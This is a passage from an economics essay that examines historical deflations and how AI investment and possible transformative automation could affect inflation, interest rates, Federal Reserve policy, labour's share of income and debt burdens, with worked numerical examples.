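| Gold-standard countries, 1873–96 | Fell about 2% a year in most countries | Output grew faster than the money supply | Grew 2 to 3% a year |
| United States, 1929–33 | Fell almost 25% in total | Spending collapsed | Fell by almost a third |
| Japan, 1998–2012 | Fell 4% in total | Spending was weak after share and land prices crashed | Grew about 0.7% a year per head from 2000 to 2013 |
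| China, 2023 to early 2026 | Fell across the economy as a whole, though consumer prices were flat in 2025 | Spending at home was weak after a property slump | Grew 5% in 2025 |

**1873–96.** Defenders of falling prices rely most on this period. Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish (2004), in *Good versus Bad Deflation*, tried to separate the effects of supply and demand in the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1913. They estimated how prices, output and money moved together, and told different shocks apart by their permanent effects:

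- A supply shock, such as a new technology, can change output permanently but not prices.
- A money shock can change both permanently.
- Any other change in spending has no permanent effect on either.

The assumption about supply comes from the way gold moved between countries. If American productivity rises, American goods get cheaper and foreigners buy more of them. They pay in gold, so the American money supply grows and prices go back up.

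Bordo and colleagues found that money shocks explained most of the movement in prices and supply shocks most of the movement in output. A shortage of money pushed prices down but did little harm to output, except in some years in the United States. They suggest that wages and prices adjusted quickly, and conclude that the deflation was "primarily good".

This is awkward for Selgin, who attributes the falling prices to productivity, but the method can't easily distinguish rising productivity from a shortage of money. If productivity rises in one country, gold can flow in from abroad, but if it rises everywhere at once, the extra gold has to come from mines, which takes years. Prices then stay low, and Bordo and colleagues would count this as a shortage of money. They did find that supply shocks tended to hit the three countries together. They also allowed for one trend in prices before 1896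 and another afterwards, so they don't attribute the steady part of the decline to any shock.

Their finding that output suffered little is more useful, whatever made prices fall. But it doesn't hold everywhere. Bordo and Redish, in *Is Deflation depressing?*, found that money shocks had a larger role in output in Canada than in the United States.

Many people who lived through this deflation hated it. American farmers thought crop prices had fallen further than the prices of what they bought, and workers in all three countries resented wage cuts even when prices fell faster than wages. Bordo and colleagues recount Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's comparison of two decades in the United States. In the 1870s, the money supply grew faster than the workforce but slower than output, so wages rose while prices fell. In the 1880s, the money supply grew more slowly than the workforce, wages fell,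 and labour unrest increased. This resembles the difference between Selgin's norm, under which average wages still rise, and a fixed quantity of money, under which they may fall. Two decades are not much evidence, but they support Selgin's view that prices should fall no faster than productivity grows.

Bordo and colleagues infer that people largely expected the deflation, because output suffered so little, but they also say that its unpopularity may mean people largely didn't expect it. Growth in the United States and Britain was slightly faster after the mid-1890s, when prices were rising. Bordo and Filardo call the period from 1873 to 1896 "a good deflation that turned somewhat bad".

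Between 1929 and 1933, American output fell by almost a third and consumer prices by almost a quarter, so total spending roughly halved. Unemployment rose from 3% to 25%. Hourly pay in manufacturing dropped by about a fifth, less than prices did, so an hour of labour became about 5% more expensive relative to goods while firms had far fewer customers.

Other countries had nearly as much deflation with much less damage. Among 15 countries that Borio and colleagues compared, the median fall was about 18% in consumer prices and 7% in output. In many of them, prices had also been falling for much of the 1920s, when some economies were growing strongly. So the size of the fall in prices can't alone explain the American disaster. The United States also had bank panics and a 67% fall in share prices. These causes overlap, since falling prices make it harder for borrowers to repay their banks.

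Consumer prices in Japan fell by only about 0.3% a year from 1998 to 2012. Much of the economic damage came earlier, after the crash in share and land prices left banks with bad loans. Japan's output per head grew 6% from 1991 to 2000, compared with 26% in the United States. From 2000 to 2013, it grew 10%, compared with about 12% in the United States.

During its deflation, Japan seems to have almost caught up with American growth per head, mostly because the United States slowed down. Japan's rate rose only from about 0.65% a year in the 1990s to 0.74% after 2000, while the American rate fell from 2.6% to 0.9%. Japan did better before the global financial crisis, averaging about 1.2% a year from 2000 to 2007. Its population was also ageing fast, so its growth was stronger when measured per person of working age. By that measure, output grew more than 20% in Japan from 2000 to 2013, compared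 with about 11% in the United States.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that any deflation ruins an economy. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of prices falling 2% a year, as under Selgin's norm, because Japan's prices fell at about a seventh of that rate. Japan might also have grown faster with some inflation.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) mostly blames weak demand for China's falling prices, though the country's fast output growth could suggest that rising productivity was responsible. The IMF's *People's Republic of China* (2026) describes a long property slump and heavy debts, which weakened spending at home and put downward pressure on prices. Strong exports helped output grow 5% in 2025, according to an IMF press release (2026), while consumer prices were flat on average and the broader GDP deflator kept falling.

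China's GDP deflator fell for 12 quarters before rising 1.6% year on year in the second quarter of 2026, according to the business news outlet Yicai's *价格指数回正，中国经济现重要拐点* (2026). The article attributes the turnaround partly to a government campaign against excessive price competition. Chinese officials were thus trying to restrain the downward pressure on prices that Jeff Booth wants governments to leave alone.

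In October 2026, consumer prices were 0.7% higher than a year before and producer prices 5.7% higher, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). Petrol added 0.63 percentage points to consumer inflation. Computers, phones and data storage added 0.26 points, partly because of demand from the AI industry. All other goods and services together therefore lowered consumer inflation by about 0.2 points.

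In July, the Straits Times' *China consumer inflation slows, factory prices show sign of peak* (2026) reported that consumer spending was still weak, which made it hard for factories to pass on higher costs. In August, the credit rating agency Fitch warned that deflation could return unless demand at home recovered, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Fitch*.

China's growth was faster during the deflation than after it. Output was 4.3% higher than a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it was 4.5% higher, while total spending grew 6% (Yu, 2026, *China’s Third-Quarter GDP Growth Edges Up to 4.5%*). Expensive fuel raises prices and makes production more costly, so it can end a deflation and slow growth at the same time. These numbers alone therefore don't show that deflation was good for China.

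## Why AI can raise prices before it lowers them

The AI boom is making computers and phones more expensive in the United States and China. Technology companies are buying huge amounts of chips, copper, electricity and construction for data centres, which house the computers that run AI. This raises demand as soon as work begins, but it increases what the economy can produce only after the data centres open and firms learn to use AI well.

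Other spending rises early too. People who own shares in AI companies feel richer and spend more when those shares go up, and anyone who expects AI to raise their income may spend some of it in advance. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that data-centre investment and extra spending by shareholders both push interest rates up, though weak housing investment has so far offset the effect of the data centres.

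Suppose an economy can produce 1,000 baskets of goods and total spending is $1,000. The AI boom raises spending to $1,030 before it raises output, so the price of a basket rises from $1 to $1.03. A year later, AI lets the economy produce 1,040 baskets. If spending stays at $1,030, the price falls to about 99 cents. But a central bank that wants 2% inflation will let spending grow to about $1,093, and a basket will cost about $1.05.

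### A model of good news about productivity

In the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), the economists Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan simulate what happens when people become convinced that a productivity boom is coming. They use a model of the US economy in which prices and wages adjust slowly and the central bank sets a short-term interest rate. Productivity here means output per unit of labour and capital combined. The main case runs as follows:

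1. Households and firms learn that productivity will be much higher in a year's time.
2. Households start to spend some of their future income, and firms invest a little more to be ready.
3. The economy can't produce any more than before, so inflation rises above 2% and the central bank raises its interest rate.
4. A year later, productivity rises as expected. Inflation comes back down towards 2%, and the central bank can cut the rate again.

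Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan then change either the central bank's response or the outcome.

| | First year | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank raises rates, productivity rises | Inflation goes above 2% | Inflation returns towards 2%, and investment keeps growing fast |
| Central bank holds rates, productivity rises | Inflation goes up much more | Inflation stays above 2% |
| Central bank raises rates, productivity doesn't rise | Inflation goes above 2% | Growth drops sharply, and inflation stays high |

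Inflation stays high in the middle row even though productivity has risen, because higher productivity makes firms want to invest more, which raises the neutral rate. An interest rate that was already a little too low then becomes much too low.

The model supports the claim that optimism about AI can raise inflation. It doesn't test whether AI could cause lasting deflation, because its central bank always aims for 2% inflation. It also assumes that productivity rises regardless of what the central bank does. In reality, high interest rates might discourage firms from investing in AI, which would delay the gains.

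Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, model firms that benefit from a technology only after they have trained staff and reorganised their work. When the best available technology improves by 1%, firms increase their investment in training and reorganisation by about 7%. Measured productivity falls by about 0.4% at first, because people who are training or reorganising aren't producing goods. Hours worked rise by 1.4%, workers earn and spend more, and inflation goes up.

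If the central bank fights inflation aggressively, inflation rises by about 0.2 percentage points less, and hours worked rise by only 0.6%. Firms still adopt the technology almost as quickly as they otherwise would. This fast adoption follows largely from an assumption that new technology is nearly useless without training and reorganisation, so firms pay for them even when borrowing is expensive.

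Bank records fit the result. Since early 2023, large US banks' commitments to lend for investment have grown about 6% more for firms in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers, even though interest rates on the suppliers' loans rose 0.4 percentage points more. But these firms also had unusually good prospects, so the records don't show how much they would have borrowed at lower rates.

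The two models give different results if AI falls short of expectations. In the March model, inflation stays high because the economy's capacity never grew. In the November model, firms cut investment when they learn that the technology they prepared for isn't coming. Workers then earn and spend less, and inflation drops below the target. A severe enough slump could cause deflation, but the demand-driven kind that defenders of falling prices don't want.

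### What AI has done to prices and productivity so far

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reviewed the evidence up to about June 2026. It found that investment in data centres had climbed sharply and that prices had surged for some of the goods they need, such as memory chips. Software prices had also risen, perhaps partly because programs now included AI features. Together, these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation.

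Memory chip prices affect households because phones and computers need the chips too. Suppose a phone costs $800, including $60 for memory. If memory doubles in price and the manufacturer passes the cost on, the phone costs $860, or 7.5% more. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that US smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record.

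Data centres also compete with households for electricity and water. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said in September that the build-out had raised the cost of both by about 5%, according to *库克称AI已从“降息理由”变“加息论据* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. She added that companies had spent only a small part of the $2 trillion they had committed to AI, so this pressure could continue for some time.

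These price rises might add roughly 0.4 percentage points to inflation. If electricity and water take 4% of household spending, a 5% rise in their prices adds 0.2 points. If phones, computers and software take another 2%, a 10% rise in their prices adds another 0.2. The Federal Reserve's preferred measure, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), rose 3.6% in the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). That is 1.6 points above the Fed's target, and AI's direct effect would explain about a quarter of the gap. This estimate excludes what AI companies and their shareholders add to demand for everything else.

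AI is only one cause of high inflation. In *Economic outlook*, a July speech, Cook cited both the AI build-out and the conflict in the Middle East, which had raised energy prices. Fuel also accounted for much of the 0.6% rise in consumer prices in September. Prices rose another 0.4% in October, according to Cameron (2026) in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*. Nobody can calculate the 12-month rate for October because a government shutdown stopped officials from collecting prices in October 2025. Over five years, consumer prices rose 22%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*. That is about 4.1% a year. At 2% a year, they would have risen 10.4%.

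Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and the labour cost of each unit of output fell 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Prices still rose that quarter, so something other than labour costs must have pushed them up, such as energy or higher markups. But one quarter is a short time, and over the whole year output per hour grew more slowly, by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

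Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan compare productivity growth since the first widely used AI tools appeared with earlier averages.

| Average growth per year | Full historical record | Last ten years | Since early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.31% | 2.15% | 2.85% |
| Output per unit of labour and capital | 1.21% | 1.09% | 1.58% |
| The same, adjusted for how hard firms use their workers and machines | 1.24% | 1.11% | 1.16% |

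Output per hour is growing noticeably faster, but the adjusted figure in the last row has barely moved. This suggests that workers have more equipment and that firms are using both more intensively, not that firms have found much better ways to produce things. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, though they expect it to eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

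### Kevin Warsh's case for lower interest rates

Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, is the most prominent official to have argued that AI will bring inflation down. His argument had three steps:

1. AI makes firms more productive.
2. So the economy can grow faster without higher inflation.
3. So the Federal Reserve can lower interest rates.

When President Trump nominated him, leading academic economists rejected the conclusion in a *Financial Times* poll, according to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*.

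Most of his colleagues accept the first step but doubt that it will happen soon enough. Cook expects "modest disinflation within the next few years", but not in time to offset the inflationary pressure late in 2026 (Irwin (2026), in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). In October, she called AI's effect on inflation one of her main concerns for 2027 (Saphir (2026), in *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*).

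The third step is a problem even if AI does everything Warsh hopes. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said in a November speech that permanently faster productivity growth may make firms want to invest more, "raising the level of interest rates". If faster growth lifted the neutral rate from 1% to 2%, for example, the normal policy rate would have to rise from 3% to 4% to keep inflation at 2%.

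Alberto Musalem, the president of the St. Louis Fed, said in May 2026 that the effect of faster productivity growth on inflation and interest rates depends on how long it lasts. If it is brief, people don't expect to be much richer, so they don't spend much more. Inflation and interest rates can then both fall because the effect of lower costs is larger than that of extra spending. If the faster growth lasts, people borrow and invest against higher future incomes, and the extra demand can outweigh the lower costs. Warsh's case for lower rates is therefore strongest if the boom is short, but he said in November that AI could keep growth "substantially higher than the long-run average".

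Musalem did mention an effect that would support Warsh's case. If AI replaces workers, more income may go to rich people, who save a larger share of it, and that would lower the neutral rate.

Some people also argue that lower interest rates would speed up investment in AI and so reduce inflation later. Musalem replied in the same St. Louis Fed speech that this takes a lot of faith that the technology will pay off and that interest rates have much influence on investment in it. The public would also have to keep believing that inflation will return to 2%. Otherwise, lenders would demand higher long-term interest rates, which would hurt investment. He wanted the Federal Reserve to restrain demand now and cut rates later if productivity does bring inflation down.

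Cook is more willing to tolerate some of AI's effect on prices. When spending shifts towards chips and software, their relative prices rise, but she expects those prices to ease as supply catches up. She said that using interest rates against inflation in a few sectors "could be a mistake", because rates affect the whole economy. She worries more about data centres driving up the cost of construction, labour and energy, which every industry uses.

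Warsh has since become more cautious. In August, he asked in *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026) whether AI would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity "and if so, when?", but did not answer. He also asked whether the price of using older AI models would fall to marginal cost, as Jeff Booth's argument would predict, and how much of the gain would go to the owners of scarce assets such as chips and energy. In September, he and his colleagues voted unanimously to raise the policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75% and 4%. In October, he warned that AI's path could be "very bumpy" and promised to contain inflation (ABC News, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy*, 2026).

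In a November speech on AI, Warsh warned of job losses and of a fall in share prices if AI investments disappoint, but he didn't mention inflation. A few days later, Jefferson said that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation (EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026)).

### How far the 1990s are a guide

The best precedent for Warsh's original argument is 1996, when Alan Greenspan's faith in information technology helped keep the policy rate at 5.25%. Unemployment was falling, and Federal Reserve staff thought inflation would tend to rise if unemployment fell below 5.5 to 6%. Greenspan also believed workers who feared losing their jobs to automation would not ask for large raises. Unemployment fell to 4.7% by December 1997, and core inflation kept drifting down.

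The official data at the time gave him little support. The first estimates showed yearly growth in output per hour slowing from 3.4% in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% a year later. After revisions, they showed it rising from 1.6% to 2.5%, according to the St. Louis Fed's account of the episode. Warsh's supporters can reasonably argue that today's figures may be missing a boom too. But revisions can also lower growth estimates, as they did for 1995. Musalem pointed out that in the 1970s the Federal Reserve overestimated productivity growth and let inflation take hold.

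The table compares the two periods.

| | 1996–97 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rate | 5.25%, then 5.5% from March 1997 | 3.75 to 4% |
| Consumer price inflation | About 3% in 1996, with core inflation falling | 3.7% in September |
| Policy rate minus inflation | About 3% in 1997 | About 0.2% |
| Yearly growth in output per hour, as reported at the time | 0.4% | 2.1% |

The biggest difference between 1996 and now is the real interest rate. Greenspan argued against raising a rate that was already fairly high in real terms, and he didn't cut it as inflation fell. The Federal Reserve cut rates in 1998 because of financial crises abroad and the collapse of a large hedge fund, not because productivity had risen. Citing 1996 as a reason to cut rates now means asking for more than Greenspan did, and from a much lower real rate. The neutral rate is probably lower today than it was then, so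 the gap between real rates of 3% then and 0.2% now overstates how loose policy is.

Greenspan also benefited from economic conditions that Warsh lacks. Musalem listed shrinking government deficits, lower military spending after the Cold War, expanding world trade and an Asian recession that made commodities cheaper. He said these conditions are now absent or reversed.

High inflation also makes it riskier today to bet on future productivity gains. By August 2026, inflation had been high for 65 months. Musalem said in May that long-term inflation expectations were rising slowly, while Warsh said in August that medium-term expectations were well anchored. If Musalem is right, the Federal Reserve has less room to wait for gains that may not come.

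Even the boom of the 1990s eventually raised demand. In 1999 and 2000, Greenspan and his colleagues worried that people who had made money on technology shares were spending enough of it to cause inflation, and they raised interest rates.

### Why slower inflation would not become deflation

Warsh and his critics mostly disagree about when AI will slow inflation and what interest rates should be in the meantime. Unlike Elon Musk, none of them forecasts a falling price level.

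Total US spending has been growing by nearly 6% a year and output by about 2%. Even if AI caused a productivity boom that doubled output growth to 4%, prices would still rise by about 2% a year if spending kept growing at the same pace.

If output grew faster still, inflation would start to drop below 2%, and the Federal Reserve would normally cut interest rates to raise spending. The table shows how fast spending would have to grow to produce 2% inflation or 2% deflation.

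| Output growth | Spending growth for 2% inflation | Spending growth for 2% deflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 0% |
| 4% | 6% | 2% |
| 6% | 8% | 4% |

AI could move the economy down the table, but the Federal Reserve would still aim for the middle column. Prices would fall year after year by design only if it chose the right-hand column. Warsh has set up five task forces to rethink how the Federal Reserve works, but he calls 2% inflation "a firm, fixed target".

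## How far-reaching automation would change the calculation

If AI could do most of the work people do now, output might grow far faster than it ever has in a rich country. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses growth of 30% a year as its benchmark for "transformative" AI, meaning technology that changes human life as much as the Industrial Revolution did. At that rate, output doubles in under three years. If total spending stayed constant, prices would halve in the same time, and cash would gain 30% a year in purchasing power. Whether people would hoard it depends on what they could earn by investing in machines instead.

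### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

Chow and colleagues expect real interest rates to rise about as much as growth does, because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save. If impatience is 1% and θ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is 1, the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 2% when consumption grows 1% a year and 31% when it grows 30%. A serious risk of human extinction would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see.

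The paper's evidence comes mainly from inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are real interest rates because their payments rise with consumer prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to come before decades of faster growth. In forecasts collected in 89 countries, higher expected growth also went with higher real rates. Halperin told Beckworth that, in the paper's best estimates, real rates rise by more than growth does, which puts θ at about 1.4. But growth in these countries seldom differed by more than a few percentage points, so applying the estimate to growth of 30% means extrapolating far beyond the data.

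Faster growth may not lead people to save less. If growth also becomes much less certain, people may save more as a precaution. And if people care only about how they compare with their neighbours, growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less.

Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, reached high interest rates from the technology instead of from savers' tastes. For an economy in which machines do the work, he gives the neutral rate as:

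r* = A − δ

Here A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, and δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out in that time. Suppose 100 robots build 40 more in a year, and 10 wear out. The owner ends the year with 130, a return of 30%. In today's economy, the return on machines falls as firms add more of them, because there aren't enough workers to work with them. If robots can do the workers' jobs too, the return doesn't have to fall.

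That return is measured in robots, though, and Korinek expects the price of machine-made goods to keep falling. If robots became 20% cheaper relative to the things people buy, the 130 robots would be worth what 104 were worth before, and the owner's real return would be only 4%.

Korinek also describes a force that lowers the neutral rate. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI save more, and how much this matters depends on their finances. This force could be the stronger one if people lose jobs before machines can multiply quickly.

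### What investors seem to expect

Real yields have risen but remain far below 30%. Ten-year inflation-linked US bonds sold at a real yield of 1.84% in November 2025 (Enna, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*, 2025). In September 2026 the yield was 2.65%, the highest since 2008 (杨, *美国10年期通胀保值国债中标收益率创2008年危机来最高，需求不及预期*). Thirty-year bonds sold at 2.97% in August (东方财富网, *美国财政部拍卖80亿美元30年期通胀保值国债（TIPS） 得标利率2.973% 投标倍数2.82*, 2026).

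Halperin concluded in March that investors weren't predicting explosive growth with much confidence. A calculation with the Ramsey rule supports him, but also shows that a low bond yield doesn't rule out investors seeing a small chance of such growth. Suppose growth is 2% for the next 20 years and might then jump to 30%. If investors were certain of the jump, a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years would have a real yield of almost 12%. The yield would be about 5% if they gave the jump an even chance, 3.3% if they gave it a one-in-ten chance, and 3% if they gave it no chance.

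The US government repays at least the original amount on its inflation-linked bonds, even if prices have fallen. If investors expected prices to fall 2% a year for ten years, they would accept a lower quoted yield on these bonds, because a $100 repayment would then buy what $122 buys now. But they would also want ordinary bonds, whose fixed payments gain value in a deflation, and that demand would push ordinary yields down. Yields on ordinary 10-year US bonds instead reached a 20-year high in September.

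News about AI doesn't seem to explain the rise in real rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* that many estimates of the US neutral rate have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day periods around major AI releases, however, four daily estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and news about monetary policy explained none of it.

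Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found a similar pattern when they studied 30 AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term bond yields fell around the releases, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the decline came around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Investors may have lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, or decided that an extreme outcome such as human extinction was less likely. They may also have expected the gains from AI to go to rich people, who save a lot and compete for safe assets.

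Unequal gains from automation could keep interest rates on safe loans low even if growth rises sharply. In Caleb Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the same model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

### Cash against capital at 10% and 30% growth

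The table applies the earlier test, in which people prefer lending money to holding cash as long as the nominal interest rate is above zero. A negative number therefore means cash would be the better investment. The table assumes a constant population, impatience of 1% and no lower bound on interest rates.

| Output growth | Assumption | Real rate | Nominal rate, constant total spending | Nominal rate, spending grows 4% | Nominal rate, 2% inflation |
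|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | θ = 0.5 | 6% | −4% | 0% | 8% |
| 10% | θ = 1 | 11% | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | θ = 1.4 | 15% | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 30% | θ = 0.5 | 16% | −11% | −7% | 18% |
| 30% | θ = 1 | 31% | 1% | 5% | 34% |
| 30% | θ = 1.4 | 43% | 10% | 14% | 46% |
| 11% | Maresca's model | About 0% | −10% | −6% | 2% |

If θ is 1 or above, lending pays more than holding cash even when cash gains 30% a year in purchasing power. Explosive growth is therefore less of a problem for defenders of falling prices than it first appears.

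Maresca's case is the dangerous one because firms would struggle to raise money for new machines. With constant spending, cash gains 11% a year and shares return more than 20% on average, but investors in his model want shares to return about 20 points more than cash to make up for the risk. They would much prefer the safe 11%, so they would sell their shares for cash. A 2% inflation target would avoid this, though with only 2 points to spare.

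The source of growth matters too. If robots return 30% a year, their number grows 30% a year when their owners reinvest everything, and more slowly when the owners consume some of the return. When output grows only because there are more robots, it can't grow faster than the return on robots. So if total spending on that output stays constant, holding cash can't return more than owning robots. The rows where θ is 0.5 require growth from better methods, not just more machines.

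### A mortgage when the labour share halves

George Selgin responds to worries about debt by arguing that borrowers' incomes hold up when productivity lowers prices. Automation could keep those incomes from holding up, even if the economy grows very fast.

Suppose a worker earns $60,000 and an owner of capital earns $40,000. The worker pays $15,000 a year on a mortgage. Machines then double output, and the labour share falls from 60% to 30%.

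| | Before | Total income constant, prices halve | Prices constant, total income doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Worker's wage | $60,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| What the wage buys, at the original prices | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Mortgage payment | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Payment as a share of the wage | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| What the rest of the wage buys, at the original prices | $45,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |

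The wage buys as much as before in every column. But if prices halve, the mortgage takes half of the wage instead of a quarter, and the worker can afford a third less of everything else. The lender gets the difference. The wage also has to drop by $30,000, and an employer who won't cut pay that much may lay the worker off.

So Selgin's defence also requires that the labour share doesn't fall much. In this example, the economy as a whole has enough income to pay its debts, but the extra income goes to the owner, not to the worker who has the mortgage. Halperin told Beckworth that AI would probably raise mortgage rates, but that borrowers should manage if their incomes rise in proportion. The worker's income here doesn't rise at all.

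The effect on borrowers depends on how far the labour share falls. If total income and the number of people at work stay constant, average money wages fall in proportion to that share. A decline from 60% to 57% would lower them by 5%, which most borrowers could survive.

Automation would also cause policies that look almost the same today to have very different effects. Economists often treat a target for average wages as similar to a target for total income. But to keep the wage at $60,000 in this example, the central bank would have to let total income double, and prices wouldn't fall. Selgin's rule lets spending grow with the quantity of labour and capital, so if output doubled because there were far more robots, spending would grow fast and there would be little deflation. Only his stricter version, which counts labour alone, would halve prices.

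The burden of government debt depends on the same choice. Halperin expects fast growth to make existing debt easier to repay, and puts US debt at roughly 90% of a year's output. If output doubled with stable prices, that ratio would fall to 45%, but it would stay at 90% if prices halved as output doubled. The government also has to refinance its debt about every six years on average, at whatever interest rates then apply. If θ is above 1, real rates rise by more than growth, and new borrowing becomes harder to afford. Halperin worries most about poorer countries, which could face higher interest rates without getting much of the growth.

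### Whether people would buy what the machines make

In February 2026, Citrini published a widely read essay in the form of an imagined memo from June 2028. As Beckworth retells it, companies replace white-collar workers with AI, and the people they lay off spend less. Firms respond to weak sales by automating more, so output keeps rising while wages almost vanish. Citrini called this "ghost GDP". Share prices fell after the essay appeared, and some people blamed it.

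Halperin wasn't convinced, because whatever the machines produce and sell earns income for somebody. This rules out ghost GDP in the literal sense, since firms don't keep making more of what nobody buys. A slump is still possible, because output and income can fall together.

Alex Imas replied to Citrini with formal models of how that could happen. In one, income moves from workers to owners, who spend less of it. In another, there is a lasting shortage of spending. In a third, people save less because they have lost their wages, so the capital stock shrinks. By Beckworth's account, Imas thought all three needed extreme assumptions and that governments would respond long before things got that bad.

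Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, need only a small fall in the labour share to produce a slump. It happens as follows:

1. AI raises the share of tasks that machines do from 40% to 43%, so the labour share falls from 60% to 57%.
2. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners, the richest tenth of the population, like having wealth and save more as they get richer.
3. The central bank keeps the real interest rate where it was. Consumption falls, and firms don't invest more because they expect weak sales.
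4. Output falls, even though firms could now produce more than before.

Suppose output was $1,000, of which workers got $600 and owners $400. In the model, owners still get $400 after the change, but this is now 43% of output, so output must be $930. Workers get the other $530, about 12% less than before. Each firm automates to cut its costs and sell more, but when they all do it, their customers have less to spend.

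In this slump, owners want more wealth in any form, even though nobody is hoarding banknotes. The interest rate is too high for owners to spend enough or for firms to invest enough.

If the central bank instead maintains full employment, output ends up 10% higher. Workers consume less at first but more in the end. Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties with this policy. First, real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed, because automation initially reduces the demand for workers faster than it raises productivity. Second, money wages are slow to fall, so prices have to rise instead, and a central bank that refuses to allow any inflation causes unemployment.

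Later, when firms have built the machines they need, investment slows and the neutral rate drops. In the simulation, the real interest rate on bonds starts at 0.5% and eventually has to fall slightly below zero. Fornaro and Wolf set the floor for the real rate at zero, roughly its level with stable prices, so the economy gets stuck there with high unemployment. With 2% inflation, the central bank could lower the real rate to −2%, which looks low enough to prevent this. With 2% deflation, the real rate couldn't go below 2%, which is too high even before the AI arrives.

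Fornaro and Wolf also propose a subsidy for employing people, with a tax on owners to pay for it. The subsidy makes workers cheaper to hire, which holds down prices, and gives them more money to spend. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they aren't forecasting a slump. They leave out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific discovery, which could raise investment and owners' spending.

The mortgage example shows roughly how much investment would be needed to avoid a slump. With stable prices, the worker earns $60,000 after the change and the owner $140,000. If the owner consumes 60% of that, the remaining $56,000 has to go into machines, houses or something else that takes work to build. That is 28% of output, up from 16% before the change. A rush to build robots and data centres could easily absorb that much money. Once the rush ended, owners would have to consume more, or the government would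 have to move income to people who would spend it.

### What would stay scarce

When robots can build more robots, only the things they can't make more of stay expensive. Land is the clearest example. Halperin suggested that natural resources could become the only scarce thing, which would make housing more expensive.

Korinek also expects "human touch" to become a bottleneck. People may still want a human priest, musician or athlete even if a machine could do the job, and the price of these services would then rise relative to machine-made goods, as in Baumol's cost disease. The people who provide them might not earn much, though, because pay could fall if millions of displaced workers compete for these jobs.

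Energy is an intermediate case. Its relative price may rise for a while, because machines use a lot of it and power stations and transmission lines take years to build. But machines can also help build power stations, so the supply of energy should be easier to expand than the supply of land.

In elsiejang1, in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, the contrast is that it might become "incredibly cheap to sue someone but expensive to eat out". The post argues that uneven progress might not matter much in rich countries, because most of what people buy would become far cheaper. This depends on what a household buys. Suppose machine-made goods become 80% cheaper in dollars and rents rise 50%:

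| | Comfortable household | Poor household |
|---|---|---|
| Rent before | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Other spending before, all on machine-made goods | $35,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of the same things afterwards | $29,500 | $19,600 |
| Change | −41% | −2% |

An index based on average spending would show rapid deflation, but the poor household would hardly notice it. If its money wage fell even 5% because labour's share of income shrank, it would be worse off.

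### Who owns the machines

Concentrated ownership would be a problem even if nobody hoarded money. Suppose a few owners receive 70% of all income and put everything they don't consume into new robots. No money or robots sit idle, but the owners' share of the country's wealth can keep growing because they own the new robots.

A central bank can deal with hoarded money by creating more, or by letting prices rise so that cash loses value. Neither measure does much to change who owns robots, since someone who owns 100 robots still has 100 after a year of inflation. Korinek warns of "unprecedented income concentration" if AI makes labour less valuable, and mentions a universal basic income or giving everyone a share of capital as possible responses.

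Falling prices can make concentration worse through debt. In the mortgage example, the worker still pays the lender $15,000 a year after prices halve, so the lender can buy twice as much with it at the worker's expense. Stable prices prevent that transfer but leave the labour share at 30%.

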